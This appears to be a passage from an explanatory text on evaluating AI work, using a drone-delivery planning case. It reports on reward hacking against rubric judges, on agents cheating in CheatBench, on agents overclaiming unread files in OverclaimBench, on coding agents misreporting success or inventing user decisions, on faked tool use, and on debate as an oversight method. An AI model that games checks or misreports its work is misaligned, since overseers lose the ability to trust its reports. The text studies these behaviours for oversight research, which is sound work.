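The same rise and fall occurs when the reward comes from a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. A cheap AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored its answers against rubrics, and these scores were the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

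Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A difference in strictness can't explain these declines, because a consistently stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, not falling scores while the other judge's scores rise.

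In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Each answer's score was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's scores came from the judges.

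Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
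| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The first row shows that an ordinary accuracy check can mislead. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with the panel's majority on more than 80% of criteria. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credits the judge gave. The judge had not changed, but the model was producing more of the answers that the judge graded incorrectly.

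A separate test on HealthBench supports this reading. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. The examples here are from the drone case:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion asks for noise limits by day and by night, and the judge accepts a plan that gives only the daytime limit.
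- **Credit for something unstated (34.6%).** The plan never promises to notify residents, but the judge infers from its friendly tone that the operator will.
- **Credit for the general topic (29.4%).** The criterion asks for the noise at bedroom windows, and the judge accepts a general discussion of noise.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. Splitting compound criteria into separate items, as *Rubric Armor* recommends, might prevent some of the partial credits.

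### A better score and a worse answer

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare a model's answers from before and after medical training judged by GPT-OSS-120B, the better training judge. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

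On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The answers became much longer during training and contained more incorrect claims.

The rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. With training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. But this evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more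 penalties to see whether its answers improved.

The verdicts without a rubric also came from AI models, which could share a mistaken preference. Human graders had supported the panel's decisions on individual criteria, but that is weaker evidence that its overall preferences are sound. Conciseness fell the most, so the judges may partly have been reacting to length. The result still matters because AI judges usually favour longer answers, and the loss of factual correctness is a problem at any length.

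Padding is only one way to exploit a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also describe models that sacrifice one criterion to satisfy another, or repeat a rubric's keywords without doing the work. A drone plan could score well for quiet by cancelling most of the clinic's deliveries, or state that "residents' concerns are central" and change nothing. They regard over-optimisation as an established finding but present their classification of how models exploit a rubric's wording as a synthesis of the literature.

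### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model has exploited, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a bias themselves. They trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, with this reward:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

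The clean score came from an ordinary AI judge with a rubric. A second judge set b to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features on each of two datasets, one for instruction following and one for healthcare.

In six of the eight settings, the training score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not exploit the bias, perhaps because its answers so rarely had the feature that training seldom rewarded it.

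The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on healthcare without an added bias raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such damage may not show up on a general test. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the model that learned self-praise on the instruction-following data scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI judge may favour some of the same features.

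The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on the real task then also made that feature more common. A short trial can therefore end before the problem appears. If the operator tests an automatic planner for a week and finds no gaming, the operator has learned little about what months of further training would do.

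Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when the exploitation began, using training logs but not the clean scores. The agent compares early answers with late ones and looks for features that have become more common. Its best version found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning one step at a time, each missed it in three runs. The tests used one small model and one bias at a time, whereas a real judge has many biases at once.

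### Hiding part of the rubric

A model that trains against the same rubric at every step can learn tricks that satisfy particular criteria. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this with Rubric Dropout, which scores each step with a random part of the rubric:

1. Remove a fraction of the criteria at random, always keeping at least three.
2. Score all the model's answers to a prompt on the criteria that remain, so that the answers stay comparable.
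3. Draw a new selection at the next training step.
4. Use the full rubric for every evaluation outside training.

To see why this might help, suppose one drone plan leads by six points because of a trick that satisfies one six-point criterion, while another leads by six points because it is better on six one-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being kept, the first plan's lead is either six points or nothing, while the second plan's lead is two, three or four points about 78% of the time. Both leads average three points, but the second varies less, so training gets a steadier signal in favour of the broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this reasoning as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

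The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. On medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

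Two criteria that require nearly the same thing weaken the method, because removing one often leaves the other in place. If each has a 50% chance of being removed independently, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and removing them together, which improved the results further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

The best scores were about the same with and without dropout, so stopping training at the right time would have worked better than dropout. The science model without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average of any model with dropout. But stopping at the peak requires knowing when the model has reached it, which the training judge's score doesn't show. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, such as a limit on night flights.

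### Keeping a judge out of training

The most direct way to find the peak is to use a judge that has no influence on training. In the selection calculation, the less accurate judge gave the top plan an average score of 5.61, but the plan's expected quality was only 1.12. A second judge with independent errors would give the same plan an average score of 1.12, because that judge's errors did not affect which plan was selected.

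Using several judges during the search also helps if their errors are independent. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 2, averaging four judges' scores cuts that to 1, which raises the winner's expected quality from 1.12 to 1.77.

The second judge remains useful only while its verdicts do not guide the search. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans, and the operator submits a new plan after every rejection. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it accepts one of the first 20 bad plans.

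Cost is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at 20 times that of the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

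gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write as though it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. But the panel's score in this comparison was also based on the rubric, so developers could not use the gap to detect that the rubric was incomplete.

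*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with tests that were easy to cheat. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding tests that the agents could not see improved detection only minimally. The result covers only clear cases, and an ill-defined problem will produce many unclear ones.

Repairing the rubric addresses omissions more directly than any of these methods. The repaired rubrics in *Rubric Armor* were better at choosing between finished answers, but a rubric can do that well and still fail after a model has trained against it for hundreds of steps. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that future research try penalising known faults and updating the rubric during training. Until someone has measured the effect of these changes, developers who repair a rubric should keep checking the results with judges that don't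 use it.

### How often finished agents cheat

A finished agent can also game an evaluation during a single task, without further training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measure how often this happens. Most of the benchmark's tasks have three elements:

- **An expectation of honest work.** For example, an interviewer wants to assess the agent's own writing.
- **A clue.** A file in the workspace reveals where the agent could find a reference answer or someone else's submission.
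- **A defined act of cheating.** Noticing the clue does not count, but deliberately opening the reference answer does.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories. One category, sycophancy, has no planted clue and measures how far an agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's views. The table gives the cheating rates for five of the agents:

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
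|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

A model's overall cheating rate is a poor guide to how often it cheats on a particular kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate of the nine models but cheated in most of the mathematical research tasks, and GPT-6 Sol cheated in all of the knowledge work tasks and none of the software engineering tasks. The rate also depends on the harness. When the researchers moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general-purpose one, its average rate, excluding the sycophancy category, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

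Phan and colleagues argue that opening a file in one's own workspace can be cheating even if the instructions don't forbid it. People rarely list every dishonest way to do a job, they say, and an interviewer can expect independent work without doing so. This seems reasonable for most of the tasks, but where to draw the line is a matter of judgment, and the reported rates of cheating depend on it. In one case there was little room for misunderstanding. After several failed attempts to design a protein, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

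Adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to work independently could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told to do its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*) that such instructions sometimes work well because current models follow instructions closely. Imprecise wording can still have unintended effects.

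Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. The benchmark also counts attempts, so it does not measure the harm those attempts would do. For the drone service, it would be safer to keep the judge's notes and any sample plans out of the agent's reach than to tell it not to read them. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

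## Judging work the evaluator cannot fully inspect

An agent that never touches the judge's notes can still mislead the operator by reporting work it did not do. Suppose the AI system delivers a 300-page drone plan and says it simulated the noise on every route and read all of the clinic's delivery records. The operator doesn't have time to repeat the work and may rely on that statement.

### The agent's own report

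In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often such statements are false. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a short review and an account of what the review covered. There are five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether payments software is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The test has three steps:

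1. Software records every line of text that the agent's tools return. A file counts as read if even one line unique to it appears, including in the work of subagents, the helpers to which an agent can delegate.
2. If the agent missed any file, an AI judge compares its report with the list of files it did and did not read. The report may admit the gap, leave it out, or falsely claim a complete review.
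3. The judge also checks whether the report identifies defects that the researchers planted in the files.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in 27.5%, so 80.4% were misleading (figures are rounded). In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. A report can also mislead without stating anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, which was true, but it had read text from only 136.

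The test requires no judgment about intent. The agent may have lost track of its work, or training may have taught it that reports of complete work earn higher scores. In either case, the log shows that the report is false and misinforms the operator who relies on it. The result also doesn't depend on the quality of the review, since an agent could claim more work than it did and still find every defect.

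Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that read something from every file. The false claims did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hard to find. But readers can see from an admitted gap that they need to look further.

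Counting a file as read after one line is generous to the agents. In 17.8% of the runs where every file counted as read, the agent had covered less than half of the text. But Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't describe agents' work in general.

### Misleading reports in ordinary coding sessions

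In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI agents, published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The study covers about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce staff's own work. An AI judge listed what each agent told the user and searched the session's transcript for evidence. It flagged statements that the evidence contradicted and statements that something worked when the agent had never checked.

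The judge classified misreporting of success as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying untested code. By this standard, 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions contained severe misreporting. Including milder cases, the figures were 34.7% and 5.7%.

In one severe case, the agent was told to interview the user before planning some software, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent recorded specific decisions that the user had never made, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. If the drone planner's survey tool failed in the same way, the planner could deliver a plan that documents the residents' consent in detail even though no resident had answered.

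The rates of 80.4% and 1.8% do not conflict, because they measure different things:

| | OverclaimBench | Transluce's study of SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Five long reviews designed to demand thorough reading | Whatever developers asked for |
| What counts | A false claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | Severe misreporting of any part of the work |
| Share of what | Incomplete reviews | All sessions |
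| Rate | 80.4% | 1.8% |

Across all OverclaimBench runs, complete or not, 54.6% produced misleading reports. The remaining difference is partly due to what each method can detect. Transluce found omissions hard to catch because the judge had to search a whole transcript for something absent, whereas OverclaimBench's software had already listed the unread files. OverclaimBench is probably the better guide for a long, tedious review like the drone plan. Transluce's figure is a better estimate of how often an everyday coding session involves a serious false report.

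### Is checking easier than producing?

Even a truthful report doesn't tell the operator whether the plan is good. Many proposals for overseeing capable AI systems rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. This is often true of equations and puzzles, whose rules list everything a solution must satisfy. The drone plan has no such list, and checking it can be as hard as writing it:

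- **Missing requirements.** To learn that nurses on the night shift sleep in the afternoon, an evaluator has to consult the residents, which is work the planner should have done.
- **Delayed effects.** Nobody can tell by inspecting the plan whether residents will get used to the noise or mind it more after a year.
- **Tacit knowledge.** An experienced pilot may sense that a landing site is dangerous without being able to state a rule. An evaluator who lacks the experience has no criterion to apply.

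An evaluator can reject a plan after finding one serious fault, but can accept it with confidence only after ruling out all serious faults.

A model that produces good work may still be poor at checking it. The software company Salesforce reports that leading models that score above 90% on standard code-writing tests struggle on VIBEPASS, its own benchmark for finding subtle faults in nearly correct programs.

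Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked for its approval. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, then reported having checked the argument line by line. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. A drone plan with no return leg could pass in the same way if it looks like other drone plans and the checker assumes the leg is there.

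### Critique

An evaluator who cannot find the faults alone can ask another AI system to look for them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it.
2. A critic, also a strong model, agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives reasons.
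3. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and decides whether the answer is correct.

In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

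In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Suppose a critic of the drone plan writes that Route 4 passes over the hospital at five in the morning. A judge who checks the claim against the timetable benefits if the critic is right and loses little if the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

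### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of AI oversight in 2018. It usually works like this:

1. Two equally capable models receive opposing answers to defend.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the answer that seems correct.

Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge can follow the argument without the expertise to produce the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each question had one true and one false answer, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

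Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share choosing the true answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of debate. The group's final score was also only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

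Combining several people's separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers instructed copies of Sonnet 4 to hold true or false beliefs and put them in panels of three. Requiring the panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the panels did not have to agree, a judge that was alone in holding the correct answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than one that was alone in holding the wrong answer (17.7%). If the expert who noticed the tall buildings in the drone case were an AI judge on such a panel, discussion might lead it to drop its correct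 objection.

Judges can also respond to style more than substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

The best format seems to depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train a model with an AI judge, found that extra rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Elasky and colleagues found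 no such benefit from extra rounds, but they tested finished models rather than training them.

### Decomposition

Decomposition means dividing work that is too long to check as a whole:

1. Split the work into claims small enough to check one at a time.
2. Check each claim against its evidence.
3. Check that the parts work together.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking one AI system's answer in rounds. Reliability depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If each happens at most 5% of the time, a false claim gets through at most 10% of the time.

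Checking many parts also produces false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, independently of each other, a plan with 40 correct claims has only a 45% chance of passing every check. A failed check should therefore be reviewed before anyone rejects the plan.

The third step matters because a fault may arise only when parts are combined. Suppose drones on each of two routes pass a house twice an hour, at 65 dB for 10 seconds per pass, as before. Each route alone averages 42.4 dB and meets the 45 dB limit. Together they make four passes an hour and average 45.5 dB, which exceeds the limit.

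Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of dividing the work in another 1,200 runs with six models. They told half of the agents to use subagents and forbade the rest from using them. Subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. They did not make the agents more open about the remaining gaps: among reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, with 600 runs per group.

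### Do these results apply to disputes about values?

The experiments on critique and debate used questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure a judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues say it remains untested whether their results carry over to work that a program cannot check.

Part of the drone dispute resembles these experiments. For example, a critic can show that a noise figure is wrong, whatever anyone thinks about the value of quiet. But if a council member switches from Plan A to Plan B after hearing a debate, there is no answer key to show whether they learned something about the residents' lives or gave in to better rhetoric. A debate between two plans also produces a winner even when the plans simply favour different groups.

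Researchers could still detect some bad judgments without knowing the right answer. Liu and colleagues kept the facts of each story the same and changed how one side argued. An evaluator could do the same with the drone plans, and also swap the order of the speakers. If the verdict changes, it is unreliable, whichever plan is better. The evaluator could also ask residents whether the AI system arguing for them has described their position correctly. A debate that passes these tests may still produce an unfair decision, but the stakeholders will have confirmed that their positions were described correctly to the judge.

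### Two research papers, judged by experts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that takes an expert to judge. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

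The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. A program could confirm that those experiments ran, but it took an expert to see that they did not support the conclusion.

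The agents also had AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the experts later found. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

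Kirgis and colleagues see signs that the models were better at judging research than at doing it. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether the models really were better at judging, someone would have to give the same reviewer some good papers too.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by these agents, and the agents acknowledged that their own reviews were negative. An agent can therefore report honestly on its work and still be unable to improve it.

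The study covers only two papers, although a repeat of one using GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were among the study's authors. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others can judge them.

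### A procedure for checking long work

An evaluator who cannot inspect everything can still make false reports easier to catch and show which parts of the work remain uncertain:

1. **Demand evidence for each claim.** The agent links every claim to a file, a log entry or an interview. "We consulted residents" needs the residents' answers and the dates when they gave them.
2. **Compare each claim with the record.** The evaluator looks for contradictions, and for actions that should appear in the record but don't. Software outside the agent's control should keep the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use.
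3. **Sample the work in depth.** The evaluator picks some claims at random after the agent has finished, and repeats the work behind them. If five of a plan's 200 claims are false, checking 20 at random has only a 41% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator should therefore check every claim that affects safety and use random sampling for the rest.
4. **Record what nobody checked.** One Claude Opus 5 agent in OverclaimBench did this well. It reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap. The evaluator should be equally specific about their own checks.

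For the drone plan, part of the result might look like this:

| Claim in the plan | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The noise simulation covered all 12 routes | Output for nine routes | False |
| Residents accept flights until 11 p.m. | No contact with any resident | Unsupported |
| The flight to the clinic takes 12 minutes | A calculation that the evaluator repeated | Correct in calm air |
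| The landing sites are safe after heavy rain | A site survey that the evaluator has not read | Not checked |

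## Deciding to accept a solution and when to reopen the question

The operator should not accept the plan in the table above. Suppose that the AI system simulates the missing routes, somebody consults the residents, and the evaluator reads the site survey. Every claim would then have evidence. The work could still continue, because a wicked problem has no stopping rule, so somebody has to decide that the plan is good enough.

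### Four ways to stop

The economist Herbert Simon called choosing a good enough option, instead of searching for the best one, "satisficing". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a person who sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Plan D, the quiet aircraft with a van for windy days, is a satisficing choice because it meets every group's threshold, though it is no group's favourite.

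An AI system can follow this procedure once it has a threshold, but it will tend to accept a plan that the judge has overrated, as it does when it picks the plan with the top score. In the earlier model, where quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a system that stops at the first plan scoring at least 2 needs about 13 drafts on average. The accepted plan scores 2.64 on average, but its expected quality is only 1.32. The parties should therefore set the threshold above the quality they need, or have the accepted plan scored again by a judge that took no part in the search.

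A budget stops the work when time or money runs out. Software can enforce a budget exactly, but reaching the limit doesn't show that the result is good. Finishing under budget doesn't show it either, since the research agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had money left when they finished the papers that experts rejected.

Sign-off makes named people answerable for the decision. An AI system can collect the evidence and recommend a verdict, but *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is not a legal person, so people and organisations remain responsible. Each signer should accept only what they can speak for. For example, the clinic can accept the delivery times, but it can't accept the noise on the residents' behalf. The residents have no single representative, so the council may have to sign for them after hearing their objections.

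Finally, the parties can accept a plan for a limited time. If the permit expires after a year, the operator has to show that the service should continue, whereas under a permanent permit the residents would have to show that it should end.

| Way of stopping | What an AI system can do | What needs somebody with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Compare plans with the thresholds | Set or lower a threshold |
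| Budget | Track spending and stop at the limit | Set the limit and decide whether to use an unfinished result |
| Sign-off | Collect evidence and list what nobody has checked | Accept the remaining risk |
| Limited time | Watch the measures and announce the expiry date | Renew, change or withdraw the permit |

The power to lower a threshold matters most when no plan reaches it, which is when EngiAgent's instructions let its verifier relax the standard.

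### Would a client accept the work?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could produce work that a client would accept. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished product. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

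The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They therefore had people compare the agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
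3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects with the second or third verdict. In 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July 2026, Fable 5 also led the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. More recently, IT Brew reported that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic do passable work around a fifth of the time, but gave no exact figure.

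The rise came partly from better models and partly from more resources and a change in setup. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise its work. The working agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out, which combines satisficing with a budget. The Center for AI Safety set budgets so that not too many projects would exhaust them, so the critic probably approved the work fairly often. Human evaluators still rejected 84% of Fable 5's work. The critic improved the results, but its approval was poor evidence that a client would accept them.

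The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted the judge so that its acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. Even if it accepted all the GPT-5.5 work that people accepted, about 65% of its acceptances for that agent were wrong. It still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, so it was useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether to accept their work.

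The researchers attribute the errors to the judge's difficulty with professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, which a judge could discover only by opening it.

Human verdicts also have limits. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but most of the early work was bad, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on the better work of newer agents would be more informative. It would also help to know how often evaluators would accept a second professional's work, since the original professional's work passes by definition. METR ran a similar check by having maintainers review human-written patches.

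The index has a more basic limitation for the drone service. For good practical reasons, Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The drone service involves both. An operator could reasonably accept the drone plan on delivery and learn six months later that people living under the routes can't sleep.

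### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators often distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is what a project produces, such as a plan or a number of flights. An outcome is what changes for people when they use or live with the output, such as how often medicines arrive on time. Impact is the long-term difference the project makes compared with what would have happened without it. For the drone service, that could be a change in patients' health or in the number of local shops.

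Two 2026 studies of AI-assisted programming show that the measured gain depends heavily on what is counted. He et al. found that authored pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If the figures for activity and releases apply to the same developers, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

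Pull requests, coding activity and releases are outputs, although releases are closer to something people can use. Downloads are a rough proxy for an outcome. The extra code may have been useful even though downloads stayed flat, because fixing crashes helps existing users without attracting new ones, and new software may take years to find users. Review and testing may also have become bottlenecks. But a manager who counted only pull requests could conclude that AI had doubled the value of the work, which the release and download figures do not support.

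### Buildings that use more energy than predicted

Building engineers call the difference between a building's predicted and actual energy use the performance gap. They measure it through post-occupancy evaluation. After people have moved in, the engineers return to record energy use and ask the occupants how well the building works.

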